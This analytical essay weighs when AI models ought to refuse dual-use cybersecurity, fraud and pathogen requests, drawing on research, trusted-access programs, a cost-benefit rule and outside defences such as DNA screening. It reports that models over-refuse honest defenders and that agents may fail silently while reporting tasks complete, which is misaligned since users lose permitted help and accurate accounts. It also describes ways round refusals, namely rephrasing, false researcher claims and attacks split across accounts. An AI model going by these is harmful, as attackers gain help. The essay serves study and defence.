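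Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. They regard the result as a failure, because authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable. But a sentence typed into a chat is not auditable, and any attacker can copy it. A model should give very little weight to a claim that nobody can check, but these models counted it against the user, so honest defenders did better by explaining less.

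All three models are now old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current products. But many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Refusals may also do more harm now that people give AI agents longer tasks. A student who is refused can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete.

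### The same request in different words

None of the people asking for help in the competition were attackers, so it could not measure how often models help attackers. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give an example of that mistake in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They sent three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy those files and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

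Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same weakness in o3, one of the company's 2025 models. Their paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describes two requests for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which asked for the same information in slightly blunter language. Either request could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone building a bomb.

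These examples were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a model errs, but they show that it can make both mistakes on the same question, depending on the phrasing. Attackers have good reason to word their requests carefully, while a lawful user may not know that the wording matters.

### Rules about content

Linder and colleagues propose that developers stop basing cyber refusals on the user's presumed intent. They worked with security practitioners, who wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and scored each one on its technical substance, ignoring any stated purpose. When two similar requests seemed to deserve different treatment, the researchers revised the scoring until it separated them. They settled on five properties, shown here with the practitioners' judgement of the request to search the cloud storage.

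| Property | Question for the experts | Cloud storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could the attack do? | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer supply? | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve a system's security? | Limited without more context |
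| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do defenders ask for this? | Low |

A series of requests about private Python code illustrates the first property. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing a working exploit for each flaw contributes meaningfully, and a model that then finds targets on the internet and attacks them carries out nearly the whole operation. The user never states a purpose, but the last request is much harder to explain as defence than the second.

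The framework still relies partly on intent. Linder and colleagues treat a request that defenders rarely make as a sign that the person may be malicious, so they judge individuals by what most defenders ask for. This is fairer than judging by tone, because a polite attacker and a blunt defender get the same score for the same request, but it will misjudge a defender whose job requires unusual requests. The framework also does not specify when to refuse, which depends on how an organisation weighs helping an attacker against refusing a defender. Linder and colleagues call their scores structured expert judgement and do not claim objective measurement.

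Safe completion, the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, applies a similar idea to the model's answer. Where refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline, Yuan and colleagues score each answer for safety, s, and for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and reward the model with

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks the pyrotechnics question, and take the following numbers as illustrative. An answer with every detail might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, and its reward might be 0.1. General guidance that points to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the rules. GPT-5 did roughly this when asked the first version of the question. It withheld the figures,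 named the relevant standards and offered to draw up a checklist for a supplier.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests. It was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with crimes. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

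The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the method, and OpenAI was evaluating its own models. But the controlled pair of models also shifted towards milder failures.

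Later work found that judging the right amount of help is difficult. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of requests that keep the task the same but vary the apparent intent. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within a set. They changed their answer after a minor paraphrase, or gave abstract summaries that were still unsafe. Some models failed to recognise that a request called for a limited answer, and others failed to keep to the limits as they wrote.

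Safe completion reduces the damage when a model misjudges someone, but a licensed technician who is misjudged still doesn't get the figures they asked for. An ordinary email contains nothing for a safety score to penalise.

The experts who scored requests for Linder and colleagues ignored users' statements of harmful purpose. OpenAI's policy instead requires the model to refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI's rule makes better use of the evidence. Attackers have good reason to claim an innocent purpose and almost none to admit a harmful one, so a model can trust an admission of harmful purpose much more than a claim of innocence. The rule also rarely affects lawful users, though it occasionally blocks a novelist or someone who is joking.

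### More context, and who controls it

A business that builds a product on a model can give the model standing instructions, such as a statement that it works for a hospital's security team. These instructions reach the model as text that anyone with a developer account could have written, so they are weak evidence of a lawful purpose. Campbell and colleagues suspect that telling a defensive agent it is authorised to analyse threats could even increase its refusals, although their study covered only users' requests. Instructions that narrow the model's task are more trustworthy, because an attacker gains nothing by writing them. If a bank tells its assistant to discuss only bank accounts, the assistant can decline a question about malware without judging why the customer asked.

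A longer conversation can reveal where a series of questions is heading. Someone who starts by asking how a type of malware works and ends by asking for code to use against a named company reveals more than any one of those messages would. Campbell and colleagues studied only single-message requests, and they recommend that developers train models to use more of the conversation. But the user writes most of the conversation and decides when to start a new one. Yuan and colleagues note that some attackers open with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then push for operational detail. A model that uses more of such a conversation also takes in more of the attacker's pretext.

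The provider can look across an account's conversations and notice pieces of an attack requested on different days, or a sudden change in the requests. Linder and colleagues consider such monitoring a necessary addition to their own framework. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case in which requests that each contributed little added up to something serious. Providers' reports of banned accounts show that they act on such patterns. But an account's history is useful only if the provider knows which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a provider cannot link requests to one person, and lawful users' accounts look just as unfamiliar as attackers', stronger protection must block more lawful users.

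Verifying users' identities gives the provider that link, and it can also establish facts that a conversation can't prove, such as where someone works. Before ChatGPT was released, Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should let people use a model through a controlled service without handing over the weights. He distinguished software controls, such as removing medical text from the training data, from procedural controls, such as vetting users and turning away anyone who wants medical diagnoses. One of his early examples was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only to approved users. Procedural controls let a provider treat two people differently when they send the same words.

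### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI now runs such a procedure for cybersecurity. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). By June OpenAI was calling the program the governance model for Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. In August it introduced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. Both levels were still in place in late November, though the models they unlocked had changed.

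Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. An individual must be at least 18, and a company's administrator must submit its application. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its cybersecurity skills and the defensive work they plan to do. It then weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could contribute to security more widely. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception.

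Approved customers may use the service only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't offer it to their own customers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also lists legal attestations and monitoring among the controls. Since September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key.

Approval has no effect until someone turns on the access. The owner of a company's workspace chooses which staff or projects may use it, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a setting before making a request. The effect of the access depends on the model.

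| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
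| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets fewer refusals on the older models but not on the newest. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI also adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. Both the rating and the adjustment can affect what a defender gets from the model, though neither depends on the defender's purpose.

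In OpenAI's tests, an identity check achieved little when the model itself had been trained to refuse. In August, the company tested its models on requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the filters around the model. Its training still led it to refuse almost everything. OpenAI had to train a variant, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

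These were unusually risky requests, so the 2.0% does not measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence. But it means a provider can verify someone's identity and still be unable to act on the result without changing the model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, differ only in the safeguards around the model.

Verification is also imperfect. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who claims to be a security researcher at a large company describes being turned down after passing the identity check, even though Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved them at once. The account is unconfirmed, and one case can't establish how often this happens. An approved user may also intend harm. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form, OpenAI says it does not expect the checks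 to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially alongside its other protections.

GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the programme, can also take some context from the customer. OpenAI announced it on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. If a tester lists three servers, the model should leave a fourth alone. It can compare its own actions with the list, but it has to rely on the tester's claim that the servers' owners agreed to the test.

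Some researchers object that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The objection is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. For other tasks, its strength depends on how many of the people Blue excludes are defenders. OpenAI has published only that "thousands" take part in Daybreak.

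### Purposes a model can judge, and purposes it can't

A model can judge a request's purpose when the conversation reveals it. Some users state their purpose, and sometimes the task makes it clear. In an example from Linder and colleagues, a user asks an AI agent to update a hospital's backup power system. Most of the request reads like routine maintenance, but the user also wants the emergency supply to start late if their own account is no longer active. That condition has no place in ordinary maintenance and would put patients at risk if the hospital dismissed the user, so a capable model can refuse without checking the user's identity.

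Other purposes depend on facts outside the conversation that a provider can check. The wording of the student defenders' requests could not show that they were taking part in a sanctioned contest, but the organisers could have registered their accounts with the provider in advance. The provider can also check an account's past requests. It can pass the results of these checks to the model, or use them to choose which filters or which model the person gets. This is only as reliable as the verification, and it excludes people who have a good reason to ask but no employer or certificate to prove it.

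Neither the model nor the provider can judge a purpose that depends on a later decision or on information the user keeps elsewhere. A security tester with Red access may pass every check and then use a client's passwords to steal from the client. The client knows whether it agreed to a test and may notice the theft, but the provider has only the tester's word that the client agreed. Verifying users would add little when the request is for an everyday email, even if everyone accepted verification, because a swindler can have a verified account with years of ordinary use.

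## When is it worth refusing lawful users to stop a few attackers?

When neither the model nor the provider can tell an attacker's request from a lawful one, the developer has to choose one response for both. Refusing is worth it when the total harm that answering would help attackers do is greater than the total benefit lawful users would lose.

### A rule for refusing

Take all requests of one kind, such as requests for a persuasive email, and let p be the share that comes from attackers. Let H be the expected harm from one attacker whom the model helps, averaged to include the many who fail even with help or are stopped by a spam filter or the police. Let r be the fraction of that harm that a refusal averts, which is less than 1 because some attackers will get help elsewhere or manage without it. Let B be the benefit that a lawful user loses when the model refuses her, which is small if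 another tool does the job almost as well.

On average, refusing one request averts p × r × H of harm and loses (1 − p) × B of benefit. A developer who gives harm and benefit equal weight should refuse when

p × r × H > (1 − p) × B

The table applies this to two kinds of request. All the numbers are invented, and the dollars stand for every kind of harm, including deaths.

| | Persuasive email | Question on making a pathogen more transmissible |
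|---|---|---|
| Share of requests from attackers (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm per attacker helped (H) | $500 | $10 million |
| Fraction of that harm a refusal averts (r) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Benefit lost per lawful request refused (B) | $1 | $2 |
| Harm averted per refusal | 5 cents | $5 |
| Benefit lost per refusal | About $1 | About $2 |
| Better response | Answer | Refuse |

Attackers are a hundred times rarer among people who ask about the pathogen, but each could do 20,000 times as much harm, so the model should refuse.

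Refusing the email requests would be a net loss even if it stopped every swindler (r = 1), because it would avert only 50 cents of harm per request and lose about $1 of benefit to lawful users. With r at 0.1, refusing is worthwhile only if at least about one request in 50 comes from a swindler.

The conclusion about the pathogen is much less robust. Refusing stops being worthwhile if r falls below 0.02, because it then averts less than $2 of harm. That could happen if another company's model will answer the same question and most attackers know it.

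Suppose that instead of refusing the pathogen question, the developer hands it to an older model, as Anthropic does with most biology requests to Fable, and lawful users keep three quarters of the benefit. B, the benefit they lose, falls to 50 cents. The older model also helps some attackers, so r, the share of harm averted, falls as well. Handing over the question is better than answering it if doing so averts more than 0.5% of the harm, and better than refusing if it averts more than 3.5%.

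### Why both camps can be right

The model has equally little information about the user in both columns of the table, so missing context can't explain why it should answer one request and refuse the other. The requests differ in whether the sixth step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds. That step says refusing everyone would deny lawful users too much, which is true for the email but not for the pathogen question. Narayanan and Kapoor already reason this way about nude images. A few more cases of the same kind would be enough to support Cullen O'Keefe's claim that safety measures sometimes belong in the model.

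A lot also depends on how broad a class of requests the developer refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about refusing all bioengineering requests, not one question about transmissibility. Suppose there are 100 times as many bioengineering requests as dangerous questions, but the same number of attackers. Then p falls to one in 10 million, and refusing the whole class averts 5 cents of expected harm per request but loses $2 of benefit. Even a refusal that stopped every attacker would avert only $1. With these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bioengineering as a whole, and O'Keefe is right about the narrow question.

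### Restricting capabilities

A year before that dispute, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed a more general version of the rule. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, wanted to know when society should restrict what AI systems can do or who may use them. They multiply two ratios:

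Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the lawful uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares how hard the restriction hits each group:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of lawful uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

A restriction does more good than harm when the product is above 1. A blanket refusal catches everyone, so both percentages are 100 and the condition becomes p × r × H > (1 − p) × B. With the invented email figures, the product is 0.05. A filter that caught swindlers' requests about 20 times as often as marketers' would raise it to 1, but the email itself contains very little that would help a filter tell the two groups apart.

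Anderljung and Hazell accept that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt, because they act a long way from the harm and the developer often lacks context. They would generally prefer to limit the damage or respond to it afterwards, and they make exceptions in three circumstances:

- Later defences are not effective enough. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to stop them from spreading.
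- The harm is very large. It may outweigh all the lawful benefit, as with DeepNude, an application built to remove women's clothes in photographs. Or it may be so large in absolute terms that designing a well-targeted restriction is worth a high fixed cost.
- The restriction hardly affects lawful users, as when a provider marks a model's outputs invisibly so that others can trace them.

Anderljung and Hazell reach different conclusions in their three case studies. One concerns a drug-discovery program that two researchers changed in 2021 to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind a controlled service that withholds the most toxic results but lets approved researchers obtain them. They concede that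 someone could train a similar program, because the two researchers used public data and software. That makes r smaller, but they think it's still worth reducing the number of people who could do harm. They expect controls on chemical suppliers to matter even more.

Anderljung and Hazell think that filtering users' prompts to prevent harmful images would probably block more lawful requests than harmful ones, and they prefer watermarks. For targeted phishing, they come close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view and think the most effective measures may be those that protect the recipient.

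Anderljung and Hazell also count effects on people other than the user. If developers shut academics out of the strongest models, for example, society becomes less able to scrutinise them. A developer who counts only what the academics would have paid will set B too low.

### Splitting the users

The rule assumes that the developer treats all users alike. An identity check, such as OpenAI's trusted access programme, lets the developer drop this assumption by splitting users into groups with different values of p.

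Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people ask the pathogen question and ten of them are attackers. H, r and B are as before. When the provider offers to verify people, 800,000 pass the check, including one attacker. The remaining 200,000 include the other nine attackers.

| Policy | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse everyone | $5 million | About $2 million | About $3 million |
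| Refuse only the unverified | $4.5 million | About $0.4 million | About $4.1 million |

Refusing only unverified users is better than either uniform policy. The extra $1.1 million has to cover verification, which is worthwhile if it costs less than about $1.37 per verified person, including the value of their time and lost privacy.

The gain from verifying users disappears quickly if attackers can pass the check. Answering verified users is still just worthwhile if three of them are attackers, but with four, the provider should refuse them too, and the money spent on the check is wasted. Verifying people who ask for emails would be even less useful, because the model should answer them anyway.

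### Measuring what a refusal averts

Of the four quantities in the rule, r depends most on what already exists outside the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a method for estimating the closely related quantity of marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
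2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven published studies of misuse with this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They consider those six insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society, but do not call them wrong.

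Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two threats, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems under attack.

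For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had been faking such images in Photoshop for years, but an open model can be further trained to depict a particular person, and then even a novice can use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Users had already harmed people with them in several documented incidents. Defences are also harder to find. Social media platforms can remove the images, but people also share them through encrypted or anonymous channels.

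Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will keep misusing the open image models already released, however good the safeguards on future ones. A refusal by the next model would therefore avert little, even though open image models pose a high marginal risk. So r is low for any single new model, and refusing is worthwhile mainly because B is low too.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk. The method helps estimate r and H, while Anderljung and Hazell's ratios include the benefits, B.

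The finding on vulnerabilities is also dated. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI might once again upset this balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

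Kapoor and Narayanan still object to relying on restrictions, partly because these cut off many lawful users to stop a few bad actors, and partly because they don't last. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the need for enriched uranium is hard to get around, but they see no such physical bottleneck in AI. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. In terms of the rule, r for a dangerous hacking request might start high and fall below the break-even point within the year. In that case, the developer should refuse until r falls below that point and answer afterward.

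The rule leaves out one benefit of such a delay because it is applied to each request separately. If defenders use those months to repair their systems, they reduce H for every later attack.

### When each release looks harmless

If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a developer can argue that its own refusals achieve little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined the safety policies that AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six of the thirteen policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, allowed the company to judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change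 did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a rival's model makes refusals pointless. Refusals would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew the other model could help them, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. In the invented pathogen example, refusing is worthwhile if it averts just 2% of the harm, so a few attackers who don't know about the other model, or can't get it running, could be enough to justify refusing.

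Developers who each calculate correctly can together cause a loss that they could have prevented. Suppose that ten developers offer equally capable models. If only one refuses the pathogen question, nearly all attackers go to the other nine, so r is 0.01. Refusing averts $1 of harm and loses $2, so the developer should answer. The other nine can reason the same way. But if all ten refused, r might be 0.5, and each refusal would avert $50 of harm. B would also rise, because lawful users would have nowhere else to go, but even at $10 it would be far below the harm averted.

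Williams and colleagues give an example from tort law. A man works in five asbestos mines, and the dust from any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the man would have fallen ill even without that owner's mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

The LessWrong post *Marginal Risk is BS* instead uses the example of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Nobody would excuse the laboratory because another one is just as careless. But the second laboratory adds its own 1% to the danger, whereas a second model that answers the same attacker may add almost nothing. The comparison suits the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which Williams and colleagues also expect to grow with each risky model, but the asbestos mines are the closer parallel for misuse.

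The same problem arises over time. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the model before it, every release looks acceptable, but after ten releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledged the danger in 2025 and called it "risk creep". It also said that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it left the question open.

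*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state what they compare a new model with. The paper distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A developer needs both, because only the baseline without modern AI shows how much risk has built up, while the one with current models is right for estimating what a single developer's refusal would prevent today.

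### Numbers nobody has

The rule is least useful for cases like the pathogen question, where a developer most needs it. Refusing becomes the better response when p rises above about one in 250,000, and measuring a share that small would require knowing the senders' intentions for a vast number of requests. If the true share were one in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 requests would contain no attackers more than a third of the time. For emails, the developer needs much less precision, because the invented p is about 20 times too low to justify a refusal.

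H is even harder to estimate. The $10 million could represent a one in 100,000 chance that an attacker causes $1 trillion of damage. If someone puts the chance at one in a million, H is $1 million and refusing averts 50 cents of expected harm, so the model should answer. No record of past attacks can settle which estimate is right. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that their numerical estimates often come from consulting experts. Narayanan and Kapoor warned of speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification" in the subtitle of a 2024 essay on the probability that AI destroys humanity. Estimates of H for a pandemic that has never happened are open to similar criticism.

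Even people who don't trust the numbers can use the rule to find out where they disagree. Two people who accept the same p, r and B but reach different answers must disagree about H. They can also compare two kinds of request without assigning a value to either. The scores that security practitioners gave for Linder and colleagues allow roughly this comparison for hacking requests.

Attackers also respond to the policy. Once a model refuses the pathogen question, most of them may reword it or split it into harmless-looking parts. If nine in ten do so, p among the remaining requests falls to one in a million, and refusing seems to avert only 50 cents of harm for every $2 it costs lawful users. But if the developer then drops the refusal, the attackers can go back to asking directly. The developer needs p to be the share of requests that would come from attackers if the model answered, which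 it can't observe while the model refuses.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping the details of detection secret, as tax authorities do, because people who know how detection works can more easily avoid it. Secrecy would slow the rewording and keep r higher. But it would also keep a biologist from finding out why the model refused her, or how to ask without triggering the filter.

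## How well do defences outside the model work?

How much a model's refusal achieves depends partly on what else would have stopped the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on outside defences against email fraud, biological weapons and software flaws, but these defences vary greatly in quality.

### What makes a good place to stop an attack

A chokepoint is a place that no attacker can avoid. Defences work best at chokepoints that few lawful users pass through and that someone is paid to guard.

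If a share c of attacks reach a defence, and it catches a share d of those, it stops c × d of all attacks. For example, if 60% of attacks reach a defence and it catches 95% of those, it stops 57% of all attacks. Better detection can't raise that above 60%, because the other 40% of attacks never reach the defence.

At the same error rate, a defence causes more false alarms when more lawful users have to pass it. Suppose a filter checks a million emails, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If it catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it blocks 990 frauds and 999 ordinary messages. At a point that only 10,000 lawful users pass, the same error rate would affect about ten of them. A point that many lawful users pass can still be a good place for a check that is quick and almost always right, such as a password check.

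A defender who loses money when an attack succeeds has a reason to keep improving their defences. A volunteer may not have the time, and a company may not bother if its competitors save money by doing without such defences.

| Point | Which attackers must pass it | Effect on lawful users | Who guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Those who attack by email | Some lost messages | Mail provider |
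| Login | Those who want to take over an account | A few seconds' delay | The service that holds the account |
| Payment | Those who want money through a bank | Occasional delays | Bank |
| DNA order | Those who need DNA made to order | Questions about a few orders | DNA supplier |
| Software fix | Those who use that particular flaw | The work of updating | Software company, or volunteers |

No defence in the table catches everyone, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan prefer many defences to one. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Several imperfect defences can do better, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat them all.

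### Phishing and payment fraud

A phishing email has to reach the inbox, and the recipient has to act on it. The attacker then has to log in with whatever they stole and, usually, get money out.

Mail filters check whether a sender's address is genuine, whether the message resembles known frauds, and where its links lead. Browsers compare each web address with a list of reported sites. A language model can remove the bad spelling that used to give swindlers away, but filters can still check the sender and the links. Google claimed in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. On those figures, up to 15 million a day still got through. Most of what Gmail blocks is bulk junk, so it probably catches a smaller share of fraudulent emails written for one particular accountant. Browser block lists protect people only after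 someone has reported the site.

Training staff to spot fraudulent emails, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, is the weakest of these defences. In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Training lowered the rate at which people fell for the emails by less than two percentage points.

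Login protection works better because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the message correctly. In research that Google published in 2019, a code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attempts to take over an account and 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on physical security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. A key works only at the genuine site's address, so a victim who is fooled by the email still can't give a fake site a usable login. These figures predate today's chatbots, but a key works the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. Attackers can still get around it, for example by persuading a help desk to reset the account.

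The payment is a better place to stop fraud than the email, because the fraudster needs a payment whether he started with an email, a text message or a cloned voice. In a 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and are held back by the difficulty of turning a break-in into money. A bank can compare a transfer with the customer's past payments, hold it for a few hours, or call the customer on a known number.

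Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attacker who took over a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to support a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model the bank was using, helped staff detect and stop the payment. Confirming a payment outside email guards against a compromised mailbox, but the spoof calls might have defeated a careless confirmation. One success doesn't show how often such fraud is caught, and Anthropic had an interest in reporting it.

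Fraud losses give a rough idea of how well the defences are working. In business email compromise, a swindler poses as a colleague or supplier. Victims reported losing about $2.7 billion this way to the FBI in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, so losses did not surge in the two years after ChatGPT made language models widely available at the end of 2022. Victims don't report every fraud, and better defences may have hidden a rise in attempts, but the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that writing the email was never the hard part of the fraud.

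Total reported losses from internet crime rose much faster, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Investment fraud was the largest category. Its victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, and may insist on the payment when a bank questions it. Cryptocurrency thefts also bypass banks' checks. CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

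More recent evidence on AI is harder to interpret. IBM researchers found that 25% of data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 involved AI-enabled attacks, according to The Daily Upside's *Act Now or Pay Later*. This figure measures how often attackers used AI, and it includes some attacks that would have succeeded without it.

Banks guard payments more carefully when they share the loss. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a scammer a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The receiving bank, which might once have left the problem to others, now has a reason to look for accounts that scammers use to collect money.

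### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert looks at any close match. They also check who the customer is and whether that customer has a plausible reason to want the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a private address.

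Screening orders for synthetic DNA has two advantages over filtering email. Few lawful customers order anything resembling a dangerous pathogen, so an expert can examine each match. A flagged customer has also given a name, a delivery address and a means of payment, whereas a swindler whose email lands in a spam folder has lost almost nothing.

Suppliers' incentives weaken this defence. Screening DNA orders costs money and delays them, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. Many of the largest companies have screened voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. This put pressure on suppliers but did not bind those selling to other customers. In May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace the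 framework. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. None of these measures required every supplier to screen every order. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments should do.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools. The screening tools were good at recognising the natural proteins but unreliable on the altered ones, which might have the same function despite their different sequences. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the tools' makers on an update. The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

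Wittmann and colleagues worked on computers without making any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been dangerous. Still, the episode is a fair example of how a downstream defence should work. AI weakened the screening, researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and a software update closed most of the gap for suppliers that installed it, though not for those that don't screen.

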